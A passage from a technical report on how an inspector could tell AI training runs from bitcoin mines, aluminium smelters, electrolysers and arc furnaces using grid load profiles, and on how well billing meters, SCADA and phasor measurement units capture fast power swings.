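| Week to 2 November | $33.10 | $102 per MWh | $60 per MWh |
| 29 November | $25.93 | $80 per MWh | $47 per MWh |
| 6 December | $19.04 | $59 per MWh | $34 per MWh |

The first revenue figure is a weekly estimate from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026). The other two are a daily settlement and a spot reading from Belov, so the three are not strictly comparable. Still, the shutdown price fell by more than 40% in about five weeks. Difficulty did not change between the last two dates, so nearly all of that week's fall in the shutdown price must have come from a lower bitcoin price.

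Actual shutdown prices are slightly lower. A site that uses 4% more power than its machines do and pays a 1% pool fee would stop its S21 XPs at about $56 instead of $59. Mines also own a mix of machines. Cai and colleagues give an average of 21.1 joules per terahash for Riot Platforms' fleet in January 2025, which would mean a shutdown price of about $38 at December's revenue. As the electricity price rises, the oldest machines should stop first, so a mixed mine's load may fall in steps.

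Not every miner follows the formula from hour to hour. Many buy power in advance under long contracts, so their decision depends on whether they could earn more by giving the power up than by mining with it. Majumder and colleagues note that Texas market rules make miners decide at least an hour ahead, before they know the real-time price. They also found no short-term link between the mines' daily electricity use and the momentum of bitcoin's price. This is consistent with the formula, because when mining is comfortably profitable, a moderate change in bitcoin's price leaves the shutdown price well above the usual cost of power, so the machines keep running.

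When the margin is thin, the same mine may switch off much more often. Revenue on 29 November was a record low, so Morris's chart from early 2025 shows mines in more profitable times. An inspector who used it as a template in December 2026 might mistake an honest but struggling mine for something unusual. It is safer to calculate the shutdown price from the machines on site and that day's revenue, then check whether the cuts in load match it.

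### Payments and charges that reward switching off

Texas miners also have reasons to stop when mining is still profitable. Most of them take part in an ERCOT programme called Load Acting as a Resource, according to Meier and colleagues, and receive a high price for each kilowatt-hour they do not use when supply is scarce. Riot, which owns one of the Rockdale mines, earns credits both by offering such services to the grid and by strategically reducing its consumption, according to its annual report, cited by Majumder and colleagues. In June, an ERCOT official expected a little over 4,000 MW of cuts at times of high summer demand from "cryptos turning off and other things", according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). Some miners also reduced their load voluntarily during a winter storm in January, as did some data centres, according to Energy Connects' *Texas Data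 Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026).

The summer afternoon cuts come mostly from the way Texas charges for transmission. The Energy Mag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) explains the rule, known as four coincident peak (4CP). Each month from June to September, ERCOT finds the 15-minute interval with the highest demand across its system. A large customer's share of transmission costs depends on how much power it drew in those four intervals, which total one hour a year.

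Majumder and colleagues calculate that a 500 MW mine running at full load in all four intervals would owe $29.76 million a year. At the same rate, a 100 MW mine would owe about $6 million. Nobody knows which intervals count until afterwards, so miners have to guess. If the 100 MW mine switched off for four hours on each of 40 afternoons, it would give up 16,000 MWh of mining. At December's revenue for S21 XP machines, that mining would have earned about $0.9 million before the cost of electricity. Even if only four of those afternoons contain the intervals that count, the miner saves much more than it loses.

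This is why a mine may shut down when electricity is cheap. In 2022, the mines that Majumder and colleagues studied cut their load as much in June, August and September as in July, although day-ahead prices were not significantly higher in those three months. Demand and price can also peak on different days. In August 2023, demand peaked on the 10th and the price peaked on the 11th, at about $4,000 per MWh. An inspector in Texas would need the state's demand forecast for the day, as well as the price, to judge whether a cut makes sense. In a country without such a charge, an honest mine might show no summer pattern.

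### Mines with GPUs, and mines that have become AI sites

Bitcoin mines use application-specific chips (ASICs) that can only hash. Some other cryptocurrencies can be mined with graphics processors (GPUs), the broad family of chips also used to train AI models. Ethereum was the largest of these until it stopped using proof of work in 2022.

A GPU mine should also look flat on the meter, because its chips make guesses without waiting for one another. If the owner linked the same chips into a training run, their power would start to rise and fall together. The fast load profile therefore depends on the job, not the type of chip. A GPU mine is the harder case for an inspector, since it could in principle switch from mining to AI without new hardware. In practice, its GPUs may lack the memory and fast connections that a large training run needs. Smolaks (2025) reports in *Crypto mines are turning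 into AI factories* that some miners had begun renting out their GPUs for research or rendering before they moved into AI.

Voica and colleagues consider bitcoin mines extremely difficult to convert for AI. Mines often have open-air ventilation, slow internet connections and no backup power, and their machines can only mine. Yet Smolaks lists Applied Digital, Core Scientific, CoreWeave, Crusoe and IREN among the AI infrastructure companies that began in cryptocurrency. Both accounts can be true because the companies kept their land and grid connections, which can take years to obtain, and built new data centres there.

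Even several years of load profiles from genuine mining are weak evidence of what a site does now, because mines can be converted to other uses. Applied Digital removed all mention of cryptocurrency from its website in 2024 while it still had more than 100 MW of mining. It then announced a 250 MW AI campus at Ellendale, North Dakota. Rosenberg and colleagues report that several mine owners in Texas have begun converting their sites to data centres. They forecast that cryptocurrency's share of the combined peak loads of Texas data centres will fall from 51% in 2025 to 23% in 2035.

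If the owner closes the mine before rebuilding, the record should show a long period of low demand. If the new halls go up beside a working mine, total demand may simply grow, and the usual summer cuts may continue in the part that still mines. Sites that combine the two made up 1.2%, or about 2.7 GW, of the roughly 226 GW of large loads waiting to connect to the Texas grid in late 2025, according to *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025), although many projects in such queues are never built.

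A mine on the same meter makes a training run's power dips smaller as a percentage of the total load but adds very little noise to hide them. At a 200 MW site with 150 MW of mining and a 50 MW training run, a 30% dip in the training run's power is 15 MW, or 7.5% of the site's load. By the same calculation as before, the mining machines' own fluctuations would add up to less than 0.04 MW. On an hourly record, this site could look like a mine that leaves a quarter of its load running when prices rise. A fast meter should show a regular 15 MW swing, which would continue when the mining machines were off.

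## What do smelters, furnaces and other industrial loads look like?

Industrial loads range from steadier than a bitcoin mine to more variable than an AI training run. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke et al., 2025) puts aluminium smelters, steel mills and large hydrogen plants in the same size class, from 100 to 999 MW. On a fast meter, a smelter or hydrogen plant should be easy to tell from AI training. Steel mills are harder to distinguish because their furnaces fluctuate at some of the same frequencies as AI training.

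### Why a potline's load is flat

The cells of a potline are wired in series, so the same current flows through all of them. A white paper by the aluminium producer Alcoa and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Alcoa and ORNL, 2009) describes lines of hundreds of cells that run at up to several hundred thousand amps, with a few volts across each cell. For example, 125 cells at 400,000 amps and 4 volts each would draw 200 MW. The current determines how much metal the line makes, so operators hold it as constant as they can.

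Smelters typically have a load factor of 95% or more. In a plot by Alcoa and ORNL of five hours of normal operation in September 2008, the load stays almost level. The plot is too coarse to rule out changes within a second, but nothing in the process would make hundreds of cells pause and restart together.

Routine work on a cell barely changes the line's total power draw. Workers remove metal and replace worn anodes, the carbon blocks that carry current into the cell. A controller adjusts the gap between the anodes and the liquid aluminium. An adjustment that adds 0.2 volts to one cell at constant current raises the 200 MW line's draw by 0.08 MW.

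A larger disturbance, called an anode effect, occurs when a cell runs short of dissolved aluminium oxide and a film of gas forms under the anodes, obstructing the current. The cell's voltage can jump from about 4 volts to 30 or more. At constant current, a jump to 30 volts would add 10.4 MW to the example line, or about 5% of its load. The operator or controller usually ends the effect within minutes. Anode effects start in single cells at irregular times, so they appear in the load record as isolated bumps and produce no spectral line.

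Operators also occasionally open a circuit breaker for maintenance, which cuts a whole potline's power to zero. They normally restore it within a few minutes, according to Alcoa and ORNL.

### How long a smelter can go without power

Each cell holds molten cryolite, the salt that dissolves the aluminium oxide, at about 955 to 970 °C. Molten cryolite is corrosive, so the cell walls need a protective layer of frozen cryolite. Too much heat melts this layer, and too little makes it grow towards the centre of the cell. A cell takes hours to warm or cool appreciably, so it tolerates brief changes in power as long as the average over a few hours stays close to normal.

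A cut in current reduces a cell's heat by more than it reduces its power. Wong, Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells*, calculate the heat by taking the electrical power that enters the cell and subtracting 6.6 kilowatt-hours for every kilogram of aluminium it makes. If 95% of the current produces metal, the subtraction amounts to about 2.1 volts, so

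heat = current × (cell voltage − 2.1 volts).

At 400,000 amps and 4 volts, a cell draws 1.6 MW and turns 0.76 MW of it into heat. If half of the 4 volts comes from electrical resistance and therefore falls in proportion to the current, a 25% cut in current lowers the voltage to 3.5 volts and reduces the power by 34% and the heat by 45%.

The operator can make up the lost heat by raising the anodes, which increases the resistance. To keep 0.76 MW of heat at the lower current, the cell needs about 4.6 volts. Its power then falls by only 13%, but the cut can last much longer. Wong and colleagues expect workable strategies to make up only part of the lost heat. In some early trials after the 1970s oil crisis, poor control of the heat let cryolite freeze on the cell floor and made the cells unstable.

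Alcoa and ORNL say that a potline can stay off for several minutes to at most three hours, depending on the state of the cells and the weather. A smelter with several lines can switch them off in turn to extend a partial cut in load. Sandbag (2024), a climate think tank, estimates that a smelter can cut two potlines together for one hour on conservative assumptions, or for eight hours if the cells have heat exchangers that control how fast they cool.

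The German producer TRIMET fitted heat exchangers to 120 of the 360 cells at its Essen smelter and has run them flexibly since May 2019, according to NRW.Energy4Climate's *Flexible electrolysis process for aluminium by TRIMET*. AlCircle's *Trimet Aluminium starts trial operation of its ‘virtual battery’* reports that these cells can draw 25% more or less power than normal for up to 48 hours, or none for up to an hour, and that this provides about 2,000 MWh of storage. That figure is consistent with a normal load of roughly 85 MW for the 120 cells, because varying it by 25% in either direction would give a range of about 42 MW for 48 hours.

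Longer interruptions can put a potline out of use. Alcoa shut down one of three lines at its Warrick smelter in Indiana because of a temporary power outage during a restart, according to AlCircle's *Alcoa Corporation shuts down one potline after power outage*.

An inspector can use these limits to check a declared smelter. If the site draws almost nothing for a full day and returns to full load the next morning, the load was not a working potline but could have been a bitcoin mine, which can easily stop and restart this way.

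### Smelters that follow the grid

Some smelters have a less flat load profile because they sell regulation, a service in which a customer or power plant continually adjusts its power to help balance supply and demand. The grid operator sends a new command about every four seconds.

Warrick is the best documented case. Alcoa's *Dynamic Demand Response* (2015) charts a flat load of about 470 MW under traditional operation and, in a second chart from 31 May 2011, the plant with 70 MW under direct control. In 2010 the load deviated too far from its instructions in only 123 of 105,120 five-minute intervals. Alcoa also offered a separate 75 MW of interruptible load for emergencies, which the operator used 52 times that year, for an average of 41 minutes.

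*Scoping Study on Industrial Regulation* (2012), by CERTS, a US research consortium on grid reliability, gives a smaller range of 25 MW above and below a base load of 500 MW. The figures are compatible, because Alcoa's 70 MW also covered slower services.

The power draw of a smelter that provides regulation rises and falls all day, but it should still look different from that of a training run. Regulation commands arrive every four seconds, so the shortest cycle they can specify is eight seconds (0.125 Hz). Choukse and colleagues recorded a training job in which most of the swings were faster. If the smelter's power jumps at each command, this could leave faint traces around 0.25 Hz, so an inspector should compare the power record with the operator's log of commands.

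Other smelters adjust their load automatically in response to the grid's frequency, a service called primary reserve. TRIMET's *Stellungnahme zum Thema Industrienetzentgelte* (2026), a submission to Germany's energy regulator, explains that this service causes short changes in load that the company neither predicts nor schedules. The inspector can check these changes against a recording of grid frequency from anywhere on the same network.

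TRIMET also writes that its smelters cannot follow hourly prices continuously and can generally cut their load more easily than raise it. It proposes reduced network charges for sites that offer flexibility of 2 to 5% of their booked grid capacity. The 25% at Essen applies to a third of the cells, so it would be about 8% of the load of all 360. Both this 8% and the proposed 2 to 5% are far below the cuts that bitcoin miners report.

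The same document defends an existing German discount for customers with a flat load, which has given smelters a reason to keep their consumption steady. In Texas, charges give miners a reason to switch off on summer afternoons. The inspector therefore needs to know the local charges before attributing either pattern to the industry itself.

The meter's position also matters. Warrick has its own power plant, and Alcoa says that when the plant covers the site's whole demand, the smelter, which peaks at 540 MW, looks like zero load to the grid operator. An inspector would need to meter the power going into the potlines.

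Over months, a smelter's demand changes in large steps as the owner opens and closes potlines. In July 2022, Alcoa shut one of the three lines then running at Warrick, which had produced 54,000 tonnes a year (Lazzaro, 2022). At about 15 MWh per tonne, which is typical for smelting, that line would have drawn around 90 MW.

### Electrolysers

An electrolyser uses direct current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Meier and colleagues write that operators usually run it at constant power because starting and stopping wears the equipment. Its load can still follow electricity prices, hydrogen contracts or the output of a nearby wind or solar farm. Most large projects are between 10 and 100 MW, so a 200 MW site would be unusually large.

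How fast an electrolyser's load can change depends on its technology. Alkaline electrolysers, the older type, can change their current by 0.5 to 2% per minute. Proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which use a solid membrane, can change it by 1 to 20% per second. If power changes in proportion to current, a 100 MW alkaline plant can change its load by at most 0.017 MW in half a second, far too little to imitate a one-second training cycle. A PEM plant of the same size could change its load by up to 10 MW in that time. It could therefore produce a training-like rhythm, though hydrogen production gives operators no reason to run it that way.

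Start-up time and minimum load provide further checks. A cold alkaline plant takes at least 30 to 60 minutes to reach full power and a cold PEM plant at least 3 to 15 minutes, but one to two hours is more common. Alkaline plants must stay above a minimum of 5 to 25% of full load or shut down, because hydrogen and oxygen can mix and explode at lower loads. A declared alkaline plant that runs at 2% of full load for hours, or goes from zero to full power in a minute, would need an explanation.

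Some plants that make other metals and chemicals by electrolysis are more flexible than an aluminium potline. Nyrstar's zinc plant at Budel in the Netherlands can vary its load by about 70 MW within minutes and has three to four days of storage, according to DNV's *Unlocking industrial flexibility*. Zinc cells use a water-based solution at moderate temperatures, which does not solidify when the power drops. In hourly readings, such a plant could look more like a cryptocurrency mine that responds to prices than like an aluminium smelter.

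Smelters and large electrolysers take direct current from a few very large rectifiers, which distort the supply current at fixed multiples of the mains frequency, called harmonics. A common design, the 12-pulse rectifier, mainly produces the 11th and 13th harmonics, at 660 and 780 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. A data centre has thousands of small power supplies instead, so its distortion should look different, although filters can remove much of the distortion at either kind of site.

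### How an arc furnace swings

An electric arc furnace melts scrap steel with arcs between carbon electrodes and the metal. *Evaluations of Simulation Models for Flicker and Harmonics* (Enlund and Erlandsson, 2026) describes a cycle of about an hour. A crane drops in scrap, and the electrodes bore down through it. The furnace melts the scrap, heats the liquid steel further and pours it out. Operators typically interrupt the melt once or twice to add more scrap.

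The load fluctuates most while the electrodes bore into the scrap. Pieces shift and fall, so the arcs keep changing length and may go out or short-circuit. The power changes erratically and by different amounts in the three phases of the supply. Once a pool of liquid steel has formed, the arcs burn more steadily.

These changes make the grid voltage fluctuate, which can make lamps flicker. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Connecting the arc furnace to the mains* puts the voltage variations between 0.5 and 25 Hz, a range that includes typical training cadences. *Arc furnace flicker measurements and control* reports that one furnace caused noticeable flicker in fluorescent lamps about ten miles away, even though it had equipment to steady the voltage, and that the customer had to limit it to 40 MW.

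Flicker meters imitate human vision, so they give little weight to the frequencies that matter most for training. By the standard that Enlund and Erlandsson used, half of observers notice a smooth voltage swing of 0.25% at 8.8 Hz, but the swing has to reach 1.07% at 1.5 Hz and 2.3% at 0.5 Hz. A low flicker reading is therefore poor evidence that a site has no one-second cycle.

Enlund and Erlandsson used recorded furnace currents in a grid simulation to calculate flicker spectra. When adjusted for human vision, the spectrum of a furnace loaded by crane peaked near 2 Hz. They attribute this peak to the furnace's structure, because the currents exert strong magnetic forces that shake the electrodes, usually at 2 to 5 Hz. For a furnace fed scrap continuously by conveyor, most of the unadjusted flicker was below 1 Hz.

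A steel mill's power swings can be as large as those of a big training run. NASPI's *Observed Oscillations with New Wind Gen near Steel Mill* (2019), a case report from a North American group that promotes fast grid measurement, describes a Nebraska mill whose load changed by as much as 110 MW during melts. One phasor measurement unit, a grid instrument that typically reports tens of times a second, detected the effects, but others in the area did not. The utility's engineers first suspected the controls of new wind farms nearby, but the pattern continued when those were off.

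### Rolling mills and other repeating machines

A rolling mill squeezes hot metal between rollers to make it thinner. Its motors draw a surge of power when the metal enters and much less after it leaves. Alcoa and ORNL list both rolling mills and arc furnaces as loads with frequent large swings.

In a mill that passes a slab back and forth, the surges last seconds, but their rhythm changes because the slab gets longer with each pass. A slab 10 metres long takes 2.5 seconds to pass through at 4 metres a second. If that pass halves its thickness without changing its width, the slab becomes 20 metres long, and the next pass takes 5 seconds at the same speed. The changing rhythm spreads the load's energy across many frequencies. A mill that rolls identical pieces in one direction has a more regular load, though changes of product and gaps between pieces interrupt the pattern.

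Large piston compressors, which chemical plants use to compress gases, resemble AI training more closely. A compressor that turns 300 times a minute can make its motor's power draw pulse five times a second for days. But a single machine usually draws no more than a few tens of megawatts. The mains frequency also normally fixes the motor's speed, so the compressor's line in the power spectrum would stay at the same frequency for years, while a training run's line should move when the operator changes the model, the batch size or the number of chips.

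Particle accelerators may be the closest match to AI training. The Proton Synchrotron at CERN, the European physics laboratory, powers its magnets in cycles based on a 1.2-second period, with peaks of up to about 60 MW. Capacitor banks keep most of that swing off the grid. Accelerators of this size are rare and well known, so it would be hard to pass off AI training as one, but they show that a strong, regular spectral line near 1 Hz does not prove that a load is AI training.

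### A furnace's spectrum beside a training run's

In the earlier example of a 100 MW training job, uneven iterations would spread the 16.5 MW line at 1 Hz over about 0.06 Hz, while a furnace spreads its fluctuations over a much wider range. Suppose a furnace's load typically varies by 20 MW, spread evenly from 0.5 to 25 Hz. Only about 1 MW of that variation would fall within any 0.06 Hz band, compared with nearly 12 MW for the training line, measured the same way. If all the furnace's variation were below 1 Hz, about 5 MW would fall within such a band. The training line would still stand out, but much less, so a steelworks could partly hide a smaller training job on the same meter.

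The mechanical resonance is the main complication because it can produce a hump in the power spectrum at 2 to 5 Hz, close to the frequency of a fast training job's power swings. The hump should be wider than the spectral line from training and should grow and shrink with the arcs.

NASPI describes the fluctuations from AI training as periodic and persistent. Their rhythm should hold for hours or days between changes to the job, whereas a furnace's spectrum changes within a single melt as scrap turns to liquid. Short recordings can mislead, however. Vanfretti (2026) studied power swings at a data-centre substation in the grid of Dominion Energy, a US utility. The swings were noticed after a line outage and at first looked like grid instability, but longer records pointed to cycling in the data centre's own load.

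A furnace loaded by crane stops for scrap and for pouring, so the pattern in its power draw should repeat about once an hour. Training also pauses for checkpoints and faults, and in one-minute readings those dips could resemble stops for scrap. A faster meter can distinguish them because training resumes the same regular cycle after a checkpoint, while a furnace that has just taken on scrap returns to the phase when its power draw is most erratic.

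Continuous furnaces are the hardest type to tell from AI training. Timing is less useful because they don't stop every hour, and Enlund and Erlandsson write that a single melting session can last a week. Much of their fluctuation is also below 1 Hz. The inspector therefore has to rely mostly on the width of the spectral line.

**Reactive power.** Some equipment draws reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment's magnetic fields without being consumed. The power factor is the share of voltage times current that does useful work. Arc furnaces run at power factors of 0.7 to 0.9, so one that consumes 100 MW also draws between 48 and 102 Mvar. Meier and colleagues cite a power factor of 0.994 to 0.995 for a common mining machine, which means about 10 Mvar per 100 MW. Modern server power supplies also correct their power factor to nearly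 1.

When an electrode touches scrap and short-circuits, an arc furnace's reactive power surges while its real power can fall. In a training run, reactive power should stay small throughout the cycle.

This check works best on the furnace's own supply, because steelworks often install a compensator that cancels reactive power before it reaches the grid. In Enlund and Erlandsson's simulations, a detailed model of a commercial compensator cut flicker from crane-loaded furnaces by a factor of six to seven. None of their compensators stored energy, so they could not supply real power for more than a moment. A real-power meter would still show the furnace's slower swings.

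### The five loads compared

The entries for mining and smelting at the scale of seconds rest on how the equipment works, not on fast recordings.

| Time scale | AI training | Bitcoin mining | Aluminium smelting | Arc furnace | Electrolysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Brief spikes when computing resumes | Steady, with distortion from many small power supplies | Steady, with harmonics from large rectifiers | Erratic, and uneven across the three phases | Steady, with harmonics from large rectifiers |
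| Seconds | Regular swings, often near 1 Hz | Flat | Flat, unless it sells regulation or primary reserve | Erratic swings at about 0.5 to 25 Hz | Flat, though PEM plants can change by 1 to 20% per second |
| Minutes | Dips for checkpoints and faults | Flat, or a ramp after a command | Flat, with occasional anode effects and short breaker openings | Rough boring, steadier melting, stops for scrap | Flat, or slow ramps in alkaline plants |
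| Hours | Nearly flat during one long run | Flat, with cuts of up to 95% | Flat, with full cuts of three hours at most unless specially equipped | Repeats about hourly, or runs continuously | Flat, or follows prices, wind or sun |
| Months | Steps when runs start and end | Follows bitcoin revenue, power prices and seasonal charges | Steps when potlines open or close | Follows steel orders and maintenance | Follows hydrogen contracts and power supply |

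## Which meters are fast enough to show the difference?

Utilities usually have several instruments on the supply to a large site, because they use different equipment to bill the customer, run the grid and investigate faults. The slowest give one reading an hour and the fastest give thousands a second. Even the slowest show a cryptocurrency mine switching off for an afternoon or a smelter closing a potline, but only some instruments show the iteration cycle, which is the clearest sign of AI training.

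### How averaging and sampling distort a swing

Suppose a training run's power swings smoothly between 120 and 200 MW, 0.9 times a second. If a meter averages power over τ seconds, the earlier formula, |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|, gives the fraction of that 80 MW swing that its readings show. For a half-second window, πfτ is 1.41 and its sine is 0.988, so the readings show about 70% of the swing.

| Averaging window | Share of the swing that survives | Swing in the readings |
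|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% | 79 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 56 MW |
| 1 second | 11% | 8.7 MW |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.04% | At most 0.03 MW |
| 1 hour | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01 MW |

The share is zero whenever the window holds a whole number of cycles, and it never exceeds 1 / (πfτ). The last two rows give that upper limit.

A meter that takes too few readings shows a fast swing as a false slower one, an effect called aliasing. It affects swings above half the reading rate, which is called the Nyquist frequency. If the meter takes F readings a second, a swing at f appears at |f − nF|, where n is the whole number that brings the result below the Nyquist frequency. A spectral line at 0.1 Hz in once-a-second readings could come from a swing at 0.1, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.9 Hz. An inspector who can change the reading rate can find out whether the line is real, because changing the rate usually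 moves a false line but leaves a real one in place.

Averaging makes power swings look smaller, while infrequent instantaneous readings preserve their size but distort their frequency. If a meter reads this training run's power every few seconds, the readings scatter between 120 and 200 MW. Some meters have an anti-aliasing filter, which removes fast swings before sampling. This prevents false lines in the spectrum, but in a slow meter it also removes the real cycle.

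### Billing meters

A billing meter sits where the site connects to the utility's network. It records the energy used in each interval, typically 15 minutes to an hour, which gives the average power over that interval. The utility keeps the readings, often for years, and in some markets the grid operator also receives them to settle payments.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems AI sites cause, compares the hourly load profile of AI training to that of a large, fairly steady industrial load.

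A billing meter can still reveal a pause. If a training run's power drops by 80 MW for one minute, the 15-minute average falls by 80 / 15, or 5.3 MW, and an hourly average falls by 1.3 MW. If the run pauses like this every 20 minutes to save a checkpoint, each hour contains three pauses. The hourly averages are then all the same, but three of the four 15-minute averages in each hour are typically 5.3 MW lower than the fourth.

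Such a pattern would be unusual at a mine or smelter, but it is weak evidence of training, because a bank of cooling fans drawing 5.3 MW would lower the average by the same amount if it switched off for the whole interval.

### SCADA readings

Both the utility and the grid operator usually receive a site's SCADA readings. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA, 2016), which runs much of the transmission network in the US Northwest, compared SCADA with faster instruments and gave a typical interval of two to four seconds between readings. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) gives one to five seconds. Depending on the equipment, a reading may be a snapshot or a short average.

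A meter that scans every one, two, four or five seconds would record a 0.9 Hz swing as a slow cycle of about ten seconds. A smelter that sells regulation can have cycles of about this length, so an inspector could confuse the two. A real training run would be even harder to recognise, because uneven iterations make its spectral line about 0.06 Hz wide. With a scan every four seconds, the spectrum covers only 0.125 Hz, so the false line would fill about half of it.

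Some control systems do not store a reading at every scan. AESO's *Section 502.8 SCADA Technical and Operating Requirements* (2015), a rule from Alberta's grid operator, also allows the operator to request only values that have changed by more than a permitted margin, which is 0.5 MW for readings up to 200 MW and 1 MW above that. The random fluctuations of the 100 MW mine in the earlier example were about 0.03 MW, so it would rarely trigger an update between deliberate cuts. A training run that swings by 30 MW would trigger an update most times the operator polled the site, if the readings were instantaneous values. An inspector could therefore learn from frequent updates that a supposed mine's load is unsteady, but could not learn the cause from them.

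Measurements of the data-centre swings on Dominion Energy's grid, described earlier, show what SCADA misses. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, report swings of 10 to 15 MW on a line supplying the 100 MW site. The swings repeated 0.4 times a second, and SCADA readings showed the line above its 90% loading alarm only intermittently. Operators could tell from the alarms that the load was high at some moments, but not that it was rising and falling in a regular cycle.

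SCADA is much better at recording changes that last a minute or more. With a reading every four seconds, it records about 15 readings during a one-minute checkpoint pause, enough to show how far the load drops, how long it stays down and how quickly it returns.

### Phasor measurement units

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples the voltage and current waveforms thousands of times a second. It fits a sine wave at the mains frequency to a short stretch of these samples, then reports the wave's size and timing, which together are called a phasor. PMUs typically send 30, 60 or 120 reports a second, each with a precise time stamp. The voltage and current phasors give the power.

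Transmission companies install PMUs in their substations and usually hold the data. When ERCOT (2025) studied how large loads behaved during grid faults, it collected PMU and fault-recorder data from the companies that connect those loads to the grid. An inspector would probably need those companies' cooperation or a separate meter.

The PMU should measure the current flowing to the site. ERCOT (2025) reports that PMU data from one large Texas load showed an oscillation in the current while the voltage stayed stable. An instrument that measured only voltage, or that was on another line, could have missed it. In a written answer to questions about *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee (2026) recommends measuring at the point where the site connects to the grid.

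Dominion's PMU data resolved the 0.4 Hz cycle that SCADA had missed. Its recorders sample at 4,800 Hz and produce 60 phasor reports a second, which Mishra and colleagues reduced to 30 for long-term study. In about a year of records, they also found that the main cycle had been near 0.7 Hz in one period and 0.2 Hz in others. This is evidence that PMUs can follow swings at training's usual frequencies, but they do not say what the data centre was computing, so the swings cannot be confirmed as training.

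### What PMUs must measure accurately

Chatterjee and Follum, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and their colleagues did their study for NASPI. They examined the international PMU standard, simulated its reference filters and tested a commercial device.

The standard defines P-class devices, which respond quickly, and M-class devices, which do more to reject interference. A P-class device must measure swings accurately from 0.1 Hz up to 2 Hz or a tenth of its reporting rate, whichever is lower. For an M-class device, the upper limit is 5 Hz or a fifth of the reporting rate, whichever is lower. At 30 reports a second, these limits are already 2 Hz and 5 Hz, so a higher reporting rate does not raise them.

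"Accurately" here means that the reported phasor differs from the true one by no more than 3%. This tolerance applies to the whole wave, so the percentage error in a small swing can be much larger. If current rises and falls by 10% around its average but the PMU reports 7.4%, the phasor error stays just under 3%, even though about a quarter of the swing is missing. The loss is usually much smaller for slow swings.

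### Why PMUs weaken fast swings

A swing in current adds new frequencies to the waveform. Let the mains frequency be f₀, and let the size of the current wave rise and fall by a fraction k, Δf times a second. The current is then proportional to

(1 + k cos 2πΔft) × cos 2πf₀t.

Multiplying this out gives the original mains wave and two smaller waves, called sidebands, at f₀ − Δf and f₀ + Δf, each k/2 times as high. On a 60 Hz grid, a 1 Hz swing adds sidebands at 59 and 61 Hz, and a 10 Hz swing adds them at 50 and 70 Hz. The PMU's filter keeps frequencies close to 60 Hz and suppresses those further away, so it passes the 1 Hz swing almost unchanged and may weaken the 10 Hz one.

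The loss depends on the filter. Chatterjee and colleagues calculate that the standard's M-class filter for 30 reports a second removes nearly 40% of a 10 Hz swing. The filter for 60 reports removes about 10%, and the one for 120 removes almost none. The filter for 60 reports removes about 80% of a 20 Hz swing.

In the laboratory, they fed artificial waveforms to a commercial PMU and compared its readings with the known swing.

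| Swing | 30 reports a second | 60 reports a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Preserved in both classes | Preserved in both classes |
| 8 Hz | Almost preserved in P class, weaker in M class | 9% lost in both classes |
| 15 Hz | Not visible | Clearly weaker, especially in M class |
| 27 Hz | Not visible | 72% lost in P class, nearly all in M class |

A higher reporting rate did not always help. In P class, the device kept more of the 8 Hz swing at 30 reports a second than at 60. The choice of filter also matters. One Arbiter Systems model offers several filters, one of which keeps almost all of a 10 Hz swing, while most of the others noticeably weaken swings above 2 Hz. Makers often keep their filter designs secret, so an inspector may have to test a device before correcting its readings.

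The filter can also keep a swing from triggering an alarm. Chatterjee and colleagues simulated a 4.8 MW swing and an alarm set at 3.5 MW. At 20 Hz, waveform data triggered the alarm, but data from a P-class filter with 120 reports a second did not. At 1 Hz, the two gave essentially the same result.

Readings also become unreliable just below the Nyquist frequency. A PMU sending 30 reports a second gives just over two per cycle of a 14 Hz oscillation, and they fall at different points on successive cycles. Aminifar (2026), in *Impact Of PMU Reporting Rate on Oscillation Monitoring*, warns that the reported peaks can then be far from the true ones and that the average level can appear to shift. An engineer questioning Chatterjee suggested a practical limit of a quarter of the reporting rate, or 7.5 Hz at 30 reports a second. Chatterjee agreed that the frequencies of interest should be well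 below the Nyquist frequency.

### The mine that oscillated 23 times a second

In October 2024, the load of a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas began to oscillate. A PMU sending 30 reports a second showed a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. A fault recorder at the same location, taking 20 samples per mains cycle, or 1,200 a second, showed the true swing of 50 MW at about 23 Hz. At 30 reports a second, aliasing makes a 23 Hz swing appear at 30 − 23, or 7 Hz, close to what the PMU reported. The PMU's filter had also removed about half of the swing.

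ERCOT reports swings of about 40 MW in the site's ordinary telemetry, which is more than the PMU showed. The telemetry probably reported much less often but took readings that were closer to snapshots, so it captured more of each swing's full size. Reporting rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a meter by.

The oscillation almost certainly came from the mine's electrical equipment, not its computing. ERCOT saw no oscillation when the site drew less than 320 MW, and it reported that some of the equipment had older firmware. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, 2026) reproduced the event in a detailed circuit simulation that closely matched the fault recorder's data.

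A slow meter could make a cryptocurrency mine look like a training run to an inspector. If the meter took two unfiltered snapshots a second, an oscillation at 22.5 to 23 Hz would appear at 0.5 to 1 Hz, where training iterations often lie. Averaging each reading over half a second would reduce the oscillation to less than 3% of its original size, or under 1.5 MW of the 50 MW swing, while keeping 70% of a real 0.9 Hz training cycle. A brief point-on-wave recording would also show that the low-frequency signal was false.

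### How far a phasor can be trusted

Ou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability and Limitation Analysis of PMU Data and Phasor Concept*, separate three sources of error in a PMU: the calculation of the phasor, the filter that follows it and the reporting rate. Faster reporting and a wider filter can reduce the last two. The first remains, because a PMU that fits a wave over N mains cycles is in effect averaging over N / f₀ seconds. Their formula for the share of a swing that survives can be rearranged as the averaging formula above multiplied by

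(4f₀² − 2f²) / (4f₀² − f²).

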